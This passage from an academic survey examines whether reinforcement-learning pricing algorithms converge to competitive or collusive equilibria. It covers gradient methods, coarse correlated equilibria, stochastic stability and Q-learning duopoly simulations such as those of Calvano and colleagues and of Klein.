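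Real learners do not know their gradients and have to estimate them from profits. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) study this case in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*. The players fix their policies for an episode of random length, then update them using only the rewards they received. If play starts close enough to a stable equilibrium, one towards which the gradients point from all nearby policies, it converges there with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough.

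For equilibria that satisfy a slightly stronger condition, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks like one over the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing the distance tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many episodes. Giannou and colleagues show that play can reach a deterministic equilibrium exactly, in a finite number of episodes, if each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps and projects only a copy of it onto valid probabilities. Near a deterministic policy, which is a corner of the space of policies, the total drifts so far past the corner that noise can no longer pull the policy away.

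Giannou and colleagues explain that their guarantee has to be local because a game may have several equilibria, or cycles that also attract play, and an unlucky run of profits can push learners out of one equilibrium's basin of attraction for good. In the duopoly, the competitive and trigger equilibria in the table are both strict, so the theorem applies to both. It does not establish which of them learners are likely to reach from an arbitrary start, or whether continued exploration favours one in the long run.

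### What play satisfies on average

When players repeat a one-shot game, low regret restricts their average play from any start, even if they never settle. This reasoning fails in Markov games. A player can calculate what a fixed price would have earned against its rivals' past prices, but a different policy would have led to different states. The rivals would then have learned from different data, and the record of play doesn't show how they would have behaved.

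D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by making a smaller comparison. Let $\pi_t$ be the profile of policies in period $t$. Each time play visits a state $s$, they calculate $A_i(\pi_t;s,b)$, the amount player $i$ would gain by taking action $b$ this once if everyone followed $\pi_t$ from the next period on. For each player and state, they then find the fixed action with the largest total gain over all visits:

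$$R_T=\frac1T\sum_{s}\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;\max_b\sum_{t\le T,\;s_t=s}A_i(\pi_t;s,b)\Big).$$

If adaptive Markov coarse regret goes to zero, no single action in any state would have brought a lasting average improvement. Each period's gain is calculated from that period's policies, so there is no need to guess how rivals would have learned in a different history.

The matching equilibrium is a lottery over whole policy profiles. A profile $\pi$ comes up at random, and then a state, with the frequency at which play under $\pi$ visits it. The players see the state but not the profile. Write $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ for player $i$'s value if the joint action is $a$ now and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. The lottery is a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium if, in every state that occurs, for every player $i$ and fixed action $b$,

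$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\mid s\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,(b,a_{-i}))\mid s\big].$$

Here $a$ is the joint action that $\pi$ prescribes, drawn at random if $\pi$ randomises. "Bayes" refers to what the state reveals about the profile, since a price war, for instance, is more likely under some policies than others. In a game with one state, the definition reduces to an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. If the lottery contains only one profile and every state occurs, it reduces to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

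D'Andrea and Light prove that the record of states and policies approaches the set of these equilibria if the regret vanishes and policies either change ever more slowly or stay fixed within each episode. They also show that the regret differs from the average regret on the learners' own estimated values by at most a multiple of the average error in those estimates. The regret therefore vanishes if each player estimates the value of the current policies accurately and runs an ordinary low-regret rule in each state.

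They give two algorithms that do so:

- The first is an actor-critic method that learns continuously. A critic estimates values from the state, everyone's actions and the player's own payoff, and an actor in each state uses those estimates to adjust the policy more slowly than the critic learns. Exploration fades over time.
- The second is a version of REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient from an episode's total reward. It needs only the player's own payoffs and actions, and the policies stay fixed within each episode.

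Both work in every finite Markov game, although the first requires that random play can eventually lead from any state to any other. The guaranteed speeds are low. For the actor-critic method, the bound falls as a power of time, with an exponent that depends on the number of players and on how many steps apart the states are. In the logit duopoly, any pair of prices can follow any other, so the exponent is just under 1/12, and halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as many periods. For REINFORCE, halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes.

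The theorem does not cover the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. Their learning rate is constant, while both algorithms need shrinking step sizes. A Q-learner's target also assumes that it will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whereas the theorem needs the value of the policies actually in use. The result is therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve in general, but it does not describe those simulations.

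D'Andrea and Light's result does not predict a price. Their set of equilibria includes every Markov perfect equilibrium, as a lottery with only one possible outcome, so it contains both the competitive and the trigger policies in the duopoly. They also prove a converse, that for each equilibrium in the set, some pair of learning algorithms with low regret and accurate estimates approaches it, though the players may have to agree on those algorithms in advance. No smaller set would therefore contain every outcome that these two properties allow, although a particular algorithm may approach only part of the set.

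The extra outcomes are not always close to Nash equilibria. D'Andrea and Light illustrate this with two firms that share a market, which is in either a good or a bad state. Each firm earns 1 per period in the good state and nothing in the bad one, and investing costs a firm 1/2. From the bad state, the next period is good with probability 1/3 if one firm invests, 2/3 if both do and zero if neither does. From the good state, the probability is 3/4 whatever the firms do, so neither invests there. The discount factor is 0.8.

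In the bad state, a firm gains from investing only if its rival invests less than half the time, and it is indifferent at exactly half. If neither firm usually invests, the good state is worth 2.5 more than the bad one, so investing once gains $0.8\times\frac13\times2.5-0.5\approx0.17$. If the rival always invests, the good state is worth only 1.5 more, and investing loses 0.1. The Markov perfect equilibria are for firm 1 alone to invest, for firm 2 alone to invest, or for each to invest with probability 1/2. Allowing a referee with one joint lottery per state adds no other pairs of investment probabilities.

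The Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria fill a region around these points. If the firms invest equally often on average, the frequency of investment can be anything from 1/3 to about 0.71. The chance of moving from the bad state to the good one is 1/3 in all three Markov perfect equilibria, but it ranges from 0.22 to 0.47 in the larger set.

The lower end of that range comes from a lottery between two profiles. In the first, firm 1 invests with probability 2/3 in the bad state and firm 2 never does. In the second, the roles are reversed. Suppose each profile is used for half of the visits to the bad state. If firm 1 always invested, it would gain 0.038 per visit under the first profile and lose 0.038 under the second, for an average gain of zero. If it never invested, it would lose 0.077 under the first profile and nothing under the second. The same holds for firm 2, so no fixed action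 helps either firm, and the lottery is an equilibrium.

But neither profile is a Nash equilibrium. Firm 1 would do better by always investing under the first, and firm 2 would under the second. Their average is not a Nash equilibrium either, because each firm would invest a third of the time and would do better by always investing. A firm that knew which profile was in use could profit from it, but these learners base their choices only on the state. Freezing the firms' policies at any point and computing their best-response gains would reveal a profitable deviation, even though the long-run record satisfies an equilibrium condition.

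## Which equilibrium the learning process selects

The convergence guarantees for gradient play hold near both the competitive equilibrium and the trigger equilibrium, so they do not determine which one two learning firms will reach. That depends on where the firms start, how they adjust and how they experiment.

### Basins of attraction and the cost of leaving

In the Cournot game on whole units, where the algorithms that Rawat tested settled near (3,3), the equilibria (2,4) and (4,2) are fragile under a simple adjustment process. Suppose the firms take turns, each moves to a best reply to its rival's current output, and a firm with two equally good replies picks one at random. At (2,4), firm 1 earns 6 whether it produces 2 or 3. Eventually it produces 3, firm 2's only best reply is then also 3, and neither firm moves again. Every other starting point also leads to (3,3).

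More often, several equilibria have a basin each. Suppose two logit firms play a long series of seasons. At the start of each season, each firm commits either to the trigger policy, which charges 1.925 until someone deviates, or to charging 1.473 throughout. At $\delta=0.95$, the payoffs are those of the earlier coordination game between 1.925 and 1.473. A firm that expects its rival to use the trigger with probability $p$ should use it too if

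$$6.750\,p+4.353\,(1-p)\;>\;4.603\,p+4.458\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is}\qquad p>0.047 .$$

Both outcomes are equilibria, but the high-price one attracts nearly all beliefs.

Now suppose each firm remembers its rival's last 20 choices, responds to their frequencies, and occasionally chooses the wrong policy by mistake. If both firms charge 1.473 and one of them tries the trigger once, the trigger makes up 5% of its rival's record, which is above the threshold. The rival then switches to the trigger, which makes the first firm switch too. A firm leaves the high-price equilibrium only if its rival has not played the trigger for 20 seasons, which takes at least 20 mistakes in a row. If each firm makes a mistake with probability 1%, one of them does so about every 50 seasons, while a given run of 20 mistakes has probability $10^{-40}$.

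Foster and Young turned this comparison into a solution concept in 1990. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. Young's 1993 method for finding such outcomes assigns each move a resistance, the exponent $r$ for which the probability of the move shrinks like $\varepsilon^r$ as the probability of mistakes, $\varepsilon$, goes to zero. In the example, the resistance is 1 for leaving the low-price outcome and at least 20 for leaving the high-price one, so the process spends nearly all its time at high prices when mistakes are rare. With more than two outcomes, one finds, for each outcome, the smallest total resistance of any set of moves that contains a path to it from every other outcome. The outcomes with the smallest total are stochastically stable.

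This selection is specific to one learning process and one menu of two policies. A different kind of mistake can change the resistances and therefore which equilibrium the process selects.

### Exploration that depends on profit

Wang and Wu design a learning rule whose resistances can be calculated in any finite Markov game that meets their conditions. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' policies, which gives the probability of every action in every state, and time is divided into epochs. An epoch has four steps:

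1. Play. The firms keep their policies fixed for a long stretch. Each records the states, its own actions and whatever it can see of its rivals' actions, possibly with noise.
2. Test. With a fixed probability, a firm checks its belief against the record. It asks how much better the data fit the best of all possible policies than the best policy close to its belief, and rejects the belief if the difference is large.
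3. Resample. A firm that has rejected its belief draws a new one at random. A firm whose belief has passed normally keeps it, but with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$ it draws a new one anyway.
4. Respond. Each firm adopts a smooth best response to its belief, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\sigma}$. For small $\sigma$, the firm nearly always takes the best action, but no action has zero probability.

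In the third step, $V$ is the firm's expected discounted value under its belief, $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $f$ is a positive, increasing function. A higher $V$ means a larger exponent and less exploration.

If every firm's belief is close to the truth, every firm is responding almost optimally to what its rivals actually do. The policies are then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks with the tolerance of the test and with $\sigma$. Without exploration, the process would stay at the first such point it reached. With exploration, Wang and Wu prove, the stochastically stable outcomes are those that maximise the smallest transformed value among the players:

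$$\max\;\min_i f_i(V_i).$$

Take a game with two equilibria, one worth 10 to firm 1 and 4 to firm 2, the other worth 6 to each. Let $f(V)=V$ and $\xi=0.1$:

| Values | Firm 1 explores with probability | Firm 2 explores with probability | Smallest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 4 |
| (6, 6) | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 6 |

Firm 2 disrupts the unequal equilibrium, (10,4), about once in 10,000 tests, while the equal one, (6,6), lasts for about 500,000. The process therefore selects (6,6), although (10,4) has the larger total. If each departure is equally likely to end at either equilibrium, the firms spend about 2% of the time at (10,4). At $\xi=0.01$ that share falls to 0.02%.

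Only the least profitable firm matters because a single exploring firm can make all the firms reject their beliefs. It can draw a belief that is wrong about its rivals and whose best response contradicts all of their beliefs. The firms then draw new beliefs, which can lead to any equilibrium with no added resistance. The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore its smallest exponent $m$, wherever the process goes next. In Young's calculation, an equilibrium's total is the sum of these resistances over all the other equilibria. This equals the sum over all equilibria minus its own $m$, so the equilibrium with the largest $m$ has the smallest total. In the example the totals are 6 for (10,4) and 4 for (6,6).

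The functions $f_i$ can also affect which equilibrium the process selects. Suppose firm 1 uses $f_1(V)=V/3$, so that it explores more readily at any given value, and firm 2 keeps $f_2(V)=V$. The exponents are then 3.3 and 4 at (10,4), and 2 and 6 at (6,6). The smaller exponent is higher at (10,4), so the process selects that equilibrium, which firm 1 prefers.

### Memory and the Cournot result

Wang and Wu prove that in repeated games, a longer memory never lowers the selected minimum if the learning parameters stay the same. Firms that remember one more signal can ignore the oldest one, so every equilibrium of the shorter memory remains available, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The minimum need not rise, though.

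A stronger result holds for Cournot competition when the one-shot game has a strict equilibrium and some other combination of outputs gives every firm more profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough periods and observe one another's outputs accurately enough, the learning parameters can be set so that in every stochastically stable outcome the worst-off firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are also identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount.

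The proof requires only one profitable equilibrium, because the process then selects an outcome at least about as good for the worst-off firm. For example, we can build one in the whole-unit game. Each firm earns 10 at (2,2) and 9 at (3,3), but a firm can gain 2 once by deviating from (2,2). Suppose both firms produce 2 until an output pair other than (2,2) or (3,3) appears, then produce 3 for three periods and return to 2. The punishment lowers a deviator's profit by 1 in each of the three periods, which outweighs the gain if $\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3>2$, or $\delta$ above about 0.81. Since (2,2) and (3,3) differ in both outputs, any deviation by one firm alone triggers the punishment. The punishment is credible because (3,3) is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

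Always producing (3,3) is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it gives each firm a lower value, so the firms explore more often there and leave it sooner.

### How long selection takes

The theorem describes the limit as $\xi$ goes to zero, but not how long firms take to reach the selected equilibrium. In the whole-unit game at $\delta=0.9$, the competitive equilibrium is worth 90 to each firm and the cooperative one 100. With $f(V)=V$ and $\xi=0.5$, a firm explores about a thousand times less often at the cooperative equilibrium than at the competitive one, because $0.5^{10}\approx1/1{,}000$. But even at the competitive equilibrium it explores with probability $0.5^{90}$, about once in $10^{27}$ tests, so two firms that start there would in practice stay there.

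A different $f$ can shorten the wait. If it gave exponents of 1 at a value of 90 and 4 at a value of 100, then $\xi=0.1$ would produce the same thousandfold ratio, and exploration would occur in one test out of ten at the competitive equilibrium. But choosing such a function requires knowing roughly what the equilibria are worth.

The tests are also slow, because the firms have to visit every state often enough to test their beliefs there, but their smooth best responses almost never choose some prices. In the logit duopoly with 15 prices, which has 225 states, a tolerance of 0.1 on a value of around 5 requires $\sigma$ below 0.00093. A firm that should charge 1.473 during a price war loses about 0.105 by charging 1.925, so it would charge 1.925 with a probability below $10^{-49}$.

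Each firm must also know the demand function to compute its best response, and the firms must start and end their epochs together. In repeated games, they need to restart the game many times within an epoch to collect data on the game's opening periods. Wang and Wu list these requirements as limits of the current version, along with the growth of the state space with memory. Their result shows that a learning rule can favour high prices without aiming at joint profit. It doesn't predict how ordinary Q-learners behave, because they don't explore less when they earn more.

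### Exploration that ignores profit

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, apply stochastic stability to Q-learners with no memory of past prices and find that it selects competition. In their games, which include a market where the cheaper firm serves all customers, the one-shot equilibrium is for both firms to charge the lowest price on the grid, and without memory no high price is an equilibrium.

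Without exploration, the learners can still stop at any common price. Once each firm's entry for that price is its highest, no other entry changes, and neither firm finds out that undercutting is profitable. Xu and Zhao then let the firms experiment with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and prove that, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the lowest price is the only stochastically stable outcome. A single experiment can start a move towards the lowest price from any other resting point. Leaving the lowest price takes at least two experiments, with a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$, because a firm that experiments alone sells nothing and so has no reason to switch.

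The wait can be very long here too, because of how Q-learning values an unsuccessful experiment. Suppose a firm's best entry is 10 and $\delta=0.9$. If it tries a price at which it sells nothing, the target for that price's entry is $0+0.9\times10=9$. The entry rises towards 9, although a firm that always charged this price would earn nothing. At $\delta=0.3$ the target would be only 3. Patient learners therefore overrate low prices that they have tried only briefly. When they undercut each other down to such a price, both earn less than their entries implied, and they jump back up. If they happen to choose the same high price, they stay there until the next useful experiment.

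Each of these rebounds lowers the inflated entry for the price the firms have just abandoned, which brings competition closer, but further unprofitable experiments inflate the entry again. Xu and Zhao model this process as a random walk towards the competitive outcome. The expected time to reach that outcome grows in proportion to the length of the walk if the walk drifts towards it, and exponentially if the walk drifts away. They simulated two firms with 100 prices and an exploration probability of $10^{-10}$. Convergence time grew explosively as the discount factor rose when both firms experimented at random, but stayed manageable when at least one of them never tried unprofitable prices.

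Their result depends on experiments being about equally likely whatever the firm's current estimates. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of trying an action falls exponentially with the gap between its Q-value and the best one. Firms then rarely retry low prices that have low Q-values, and the larger the gap, the less likely they are to leave a high price. Xu and Zhao cite a proof by Dolgopolov that mutual cooperation can then be stochastically stable in the prisoner's dilemma, even for learners without memory, although it would still not be an equilibrium.

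### Exploration that never stops

A firm that wants to notice changes in demand has to keep exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer study Q-learners that remember one period of a prisoner's dilemma and keep both their exploration probability $\epsilon$ and their learning rate constant. These learners never settle on one of the 256 possible pairs of policies but keep moving among them, so the useful question is what share of the time they spend in each.

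Of the three memory-one equilibria, only win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after an accidental defection. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare it with always defect. A pair of learners leaves an equilibrium when noise reverses the order of two Q-values in some state, so that the wrong action looks better. This should happen most easily in the state where the two values are closest, and Meylahn and Schäfer use that smallest gap to measure stability.

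The gaps are simple when exploration is negligible. Under always defect, a player who cooperates once loses $P-S$. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once loses $\delta(R-P)-(T-R)$. With exploration at rate $\epsilon$, setting the two gaps equal gives a critical discount factor:

$$\delta^c=\frac{2\,(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\epsilon)\,\big[\,2(R-P)+\epsilon\,(P+S-R-T)\,\big]} .$$

Cooperation should dominate when $\delta>\delta^c$. Take $T=1$, $S=0$, $P=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. If the reward for mutual cooperation is $R=0.8$, the threshold $\delta^c$ is $0.6/1.107\approx0.54$. If $R=0.6$, it is $1.0/0.765\approx1.31$. Discount factors cannot exceed 1, so in the second case cooperation should never dominate, however patient the learners are. The threshold reaches 1 at $R\approx0.66$.

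The same formula applies to the logit duopoly if each firm has only two prices, 1.473 and a higher one. Again with $\epsilon=0.1$:

| Higher price | $T$ | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $\delta^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.338 | 0.223 | 0.118 | 1.56 |
| 1.699 | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.68 |

The formula predicts that competition dominates when the alternative is the monopoly price, but that patient learners will mostly cooperate at a price halfway between the benchmarks. At the halfway price, firms earn only a little less than at the monopoly price, a rival gains less by undercutting, and the firm that is undercut loses less. Under Wang and Wu's rule, by contrast, the more profitable equilibrium is always the harder one for identical firms to leave. For these Q-learners, the outcome depends on how much a single wrong action reduces profit, so a very profitable equilibrium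 can be easy to upset.

### Testing the critical discount factor

Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, each from ten different starting tables and for 200 million periods. They then treated the formula as a yes-or-no prediction of whether cooperation would dominate, and scored it with the macro F1 measure. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. By their summary, the scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, but they depend on what counts as cooperation:

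| Test for cooperation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative policies take more than half of the time spent in five common policy pairs | 0.91–0.92 |
| Both players defect in fewer than half of all periods | about 0.95 |
| Both players cooperate in at least half of all periods | 0.6–0.7 |
| Both cooperate at least half as often as under uninterrupted win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

The formula therefore predicts well where defection stops dominating, but it is much weaker at predicting full cooperation. Near the threshold, only one player defects in many of the periods, and each player is the defector about equally often. Exploration also limits how much cooperation is possible. At an exploration rate of 0.2, two players who never abandoned win-stay, lose-shift would both cooperate in only about two thirds of periods. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared in the simulations.

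The step from Q-value gaps to time shares is heuristic. It ignores the learning rate and the size of the fluctuations, which may differ between equilibria. It also assumes that the players spend all their time at equilibria, which Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge is false.

The proof shows that, if the learning rate is low enough, the players keep returning to every pair of policies in which each is a best response to some opponent policy. The claim that the time shares settle at unique values is a conjecture. The proof applies only to learning rates far below those simulated. Even at the lowest simulated discount factor, 0.55, it requires a rate below about 0.0004, while the simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

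The simulations are limited to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 because slower learners still depended on their starting tables after 200 million periods. The score was 0.85 when both rates were 0.05 and 0.82 when both were 0.025. The highest discount factor was 0.85 because the process mixed too slowly above that. The pricing experiments with fading exploration and a discount factor of 0.95 fall outside these ranges, so the two-price calculation above is at most suggestive for them.

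### What the firms observe

Even with the same exploration and market, the outcome can depend on the information that the firms condition on. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies actor-critic learners in a Cournot duopoly. Each firm has a policy that gives one output for each state, and a separate estimate of Q-values. It repeatedly moves the policy towards the output with the highest estimated value, in small steps that shrink over time and include some random noise. Possnig proves that in the long run the policies follow a differential equation in which each firm moves towards its best response to the other's current policy. The learners have a positive probability of reaching an equilibrium that attracts nearby policies, and zero probability of reaching an unstable one.

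In this market the price is either low or high, and the low price becomes more likely as total output rises. The firms share a state with two values, A and B. Whether they can learn to repeat the one-shot equilibrium depends on two numbers. One is the slope $\beta$ of the one-shot best response, which lies between −1 and 0 under Possnig's assumptions. The other is a dynamic term:

$$D=\frac{\delta\,(P'_{AB}+P'_{BA})}{1-\delta+\delta\,(P_{AB}+P_{BA})}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}} .$$

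$P_{AB}$ is the probability of moving from A to B, and $P'_{AB}$ is its response to a small rise in a firm's output. The ratio $u_2/u_{11}$ measures the damage from a rival's extra output relative to the curvature of a firm's own profit. The competitive equilibrium is unstable if $|\beta+D|>1$.

Suppose the state is A if last period's price was low and B if it was high. Then $P_{AB}$ is the probability of a high price and $P_{BA}$ the probability of a low one. They add up to 1, so their responses to output cancel and $D=0$. The condition is then the same as for firms that respond only to one-shot profit, and the competitive equilibrium can be learned.

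Now suppose a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. The probability of leaving each state is then the chance of a low price there, so the responses of the two probabilities add up instead of cancelling. If one firm starts producing slightly more in state A, that state becomes less profitable for its rival, which would now rather be in B. The rival therefore also produces more in A, to make a low price more likely, and less in B, to stay there. This response reinforces the original deviation, and the firms move away from the competitive outputs.

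In Possnig's numerical example, $\delta=0.98$, $\beta=-0.5$ and $D=2.28$, so the sum is 1.78 and the competitive equilibrium, in which each firm produces 1.58, is unstable. The same market has a stable equilibrium in which each firm produces 1.52 in one state and 1.94 in the other, and a second one with the states reversed. The high output works as a punishment. For average output to be below the competitive level, the firms must spend at least 86% of periods in the low-output state.

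Possnig ran 96 simulations of 25,000 periods for each kind of state, starting close to the competitive equilibrium. When the state was last period's price, every run stayed nearby. With the switching state, every run moved away, and most ended near one of the two collusive equilibria, split roughly evenly between them. Starting much further away did not change where the runs ended. The simulated firms used exact Q-values, which real learners would have to estimate, so the runs illustrate the differential equation more than they test a working algorithm.

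In the logit duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, the next state depends only on current prices, as it does when Possnig's firms observe last period's price. Possnig's theorem does not cover the logit duopoly, because it assumes continuous actions and random transitions between states. It also does not give the probability that learners reach a particular stable equilibrium when there are several.

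## Q-learning in simulated duopolies

Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium, if any, two Q-learners will reach in the logit duopoly, so economists have simulated them. Most later work either copies or disputes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Their learners settled on prices well above the competitive price of 1.473, and researchers have since debated why.

### The standard experiment

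The learners play the baseline logit duopoly, with 15 prices, one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Each firm's Q-table starts with the values the firm would earn if its rival priced at random forever.

The designer has to choose the learning rate $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ at which exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of each, with $\alpha$ from 0.025 to 0.25 and $\beta$ up to $2\times10^{-5}$, and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination. Most of their detailed results are for $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$. At that $\beta$, the probability of exploring is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to about 2% after a million.

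A visit to an entry in a firm's Q-table is purely random if both firms experimented last period and that firm experiments now. This happens in period $t$ with probability $e^{-3\beta t}$. Summed over a session, that gives $1/(3\beta)\approx83,000$ such periods, or about 25 visits for each of the 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues count slightly differently and get about 20. After that many visits, the starting value makes up only about 3% of an entry.

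A session ends when the price with the highest Q-value has stayed the same for both firms in every state for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods. Nearly all sessions met the first condition. With $\alpha=0.125$ and $\beta=10^{-5}$, they took 850,000 periods on average to do so. By then each firm was experimenting about once in 5,000 periods, so the policies were stable partly because the firms had almost stopped collecting new information.

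### Prices and profits

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of the two settings. It was 85% in the detailed experiment, where firms that settled on the same price most often chose 1.78. That price is about 68% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it yields 87% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing.

Identical firms often ended behaving differently. Only 28% of sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price, and another 37% ended with constant but unequal prices. The remaining 36% ended in cycles, mostly of two periods. Calvano and colleagues suggest that many of the two-period cycles hover around a target price that is not on the grid. Longer cycles occurred in 12% of sessions and came with lower profits.

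To see whether the learners could price competitively, Calvano and colleagues made collusion impossible or unprofitable. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the 0.39 needed for a trigger strategy to sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that rounding to the grid can produce. Learners with no memory also earned only slightly more than rounding would explain.

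Removing a firm's memory leaves it unable to punish, but also cuts its table from 3,375 entries to 15. If $\beta$ stays the same, the firm tries each price at random almost 17,000 times, so it is also far better informed. The test with impatient firms is cleaner because it keeps the full table. In that test, however, the profit gain rises slightly again at discount factors below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to faster effective learning, because a lower discount factor gives new profits more weight relative to old estimates.

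### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that firms punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues therefore took pairs of learners that had converged, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies.

On average, a price war followed. Both firms charged low prices in the next period and then raised them step by step, usually returning to the old level after five to seven periods. In the detailed experiment, more than 95% of the deviations reduced the deviating firm's total discounted profit.

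If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.58 earns about 0.353 for one period. In the price war that follows, its rival charges about 1.54 in the next period, while the firm itself charges about 1.55 and earns about 0.25. Its loss in that period alone is more than twice its gain from the cut, and prices take several more periods to recover. Overall, the cut lowers the firm's discounted profit by 3–4%.

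Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of reward and punishment, and they have some good evidence. After a small price cut, both firms lower their prices further in the next period, which would not happen in a system that drifted back to its resting point after a disturbance. Harsher responses also went with higher profits across the settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (correlation 0.76).

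The punishment is milder and shorter than a grim trigger. Prices stay well above 1.473 even during the price war, and no pair of learners ended with a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments would keep setting it off, and both firms would be stuck at low prices until they happened to experiment together.

The learners react to other deviations as well as undercutting. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, prices starting from any state other than the long-run one first moved towards the low end of the grid and then climbed back. Epivent and Lambin pointed out that the learners also punish a rival for raising its price. Grim trigger does this too, so this behaviour doesn't refute the collusive reading, but it is hard to see why a firm would learn it by trial and error. The price-cut test shows that undercutting once isn't profitable against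 these policies, but it gives less evidence about how the firms came to have them.

Each firm also learns a strategy specific to its rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched converged learners with new rivals and switched off exploration, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Different pairs had evidently settled on different arrangements, as expected in a game with many equilibria.

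### More firms, unequal costs and random demand

Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Baseline duopoly | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Three firms, more exploration and slower learning | about 75% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One firm's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
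| Small demand shocks that firms cannot see in advance | 80% |
| Larger demand shocks of the same kind | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Identical products | above 77% |

The figures for three and four firms need some care because each firm's table grows to about 50,000 entries with three firms and 760,000 with four, while $\beta$ stays the same. By the earlier calculation, an entry gets about one purely random visit with three firms, and most entries get none with four. Much of a firm's table probably stays close to its starting values, so it is unclear how far the 56% reflects learned reactions to rivals.

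When costs differ, the firms have to settle how to split the profit as well as how high to price. Joint profit is highest when the efficient firm expands and the inefficient one contracts, but the learners favoured the inefficient firm. When one firm's cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the high-cost firm's profit rose 44% more, relative to its competitive profit, than its rival's did. Calvano and colleagues conclude that asymmetry lowers total profit mainly because of how the firms share it, rather than because they find it harder to coordinate.

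In these simulations the firms set prices before they know the level of demand. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, lets them see the demand shock first, as if they bought the same forecast from a third party. At high discount factors, the firms charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was high or low. Ye attributes this rigidity to collusive strategies.

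### Alternating moves

Pricing programs rarely update at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, ran Q-learners in Maskin and Tirole's alternating-move market. With the seven prices of the original example, each firm's table has 49 entries, one for each combination of its own price and its rival's current price. The learners can respond to a price cut without remembering past prices.

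Because a price stays in force for two periods, a firm that charges $p$ in response to the rival's price $p_j$ revises its estimate towards

$$\pi(p,p_j)+\delta\,\pi(p,p_j')+\delta^2\max_{p'}Q(p',p_j'),$$

where $p_j'$ is the rival's reply. The update therefore waits until the firm has seen that reply. Klein set $\alpha=0.3$ and $\delta=0.95$ and let exploration fade over 500,000 periods.

In 667 of 1,000 runs, neither firm could gain by changing its policy. The market price was constant in all of these runs, and in 241 of them the firms earned the maximum joint profit, 0.125 each per period. In most of the other runs, prices fell gradually and then jumped back up. Klein compared profits with those of a competitive price cycle, about 0.061 per firm and period, because marginal-cost pricing isn't a Markov perfect outcome in this game when firms are patient. Average profits were between this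 benchmark and the joint maximum.

Klein repeated the forced price cut on the 241 most profitable runs. The cut set off a downward price spiral that cost the deviating firm more than it had gained. In each run, the price then jumped back to the monopoly level in one step, but the jumps came in different periods, so the average price recovered gradually.

These are Nash equilibria but not Markov perfect, because Maskin and Tirole's equilibria require firms to randomise at some prices, and a Q-learner that has stopped exploring always picks a single price.

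With 25 prices instead of seven, the learners almost never reached an equilibrium. They ended in Edgeworth cycles in which the same firm always raised its price first, because Q-learners can't randomise over who does so. Its rival waited, undercut it and earned at least about as much as it would at the monopoly price. The rival's policy was a best response, but the firm that raised its price first could have earned more with a different policy. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark, so prices in this market can stay high even when the learners don't reach an equilibrium.

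### How long the learning takes

If a period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods take eight years, but profits start to rise long before a session converges. Firms could also train their programs in advance, although the rematching result suggests that much of what the programs learn would not carry over to a new rival.

*Artificial Collusion* makes a related objection: Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for what the firm is trying to maximise. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 92 periods, or about eight hours if periods last five minutes, makes up less than 1% of a firm's discounted profit. A firm that discounted like this would not accept years of experimentation to reach a high price at the end. A realistic discount factor for such short periods would be much closer to 1, but Q-learning works badly there. In both Calvano and colleagues' simulations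 and Klein's, profits fell when the discount factor came very close to 1.

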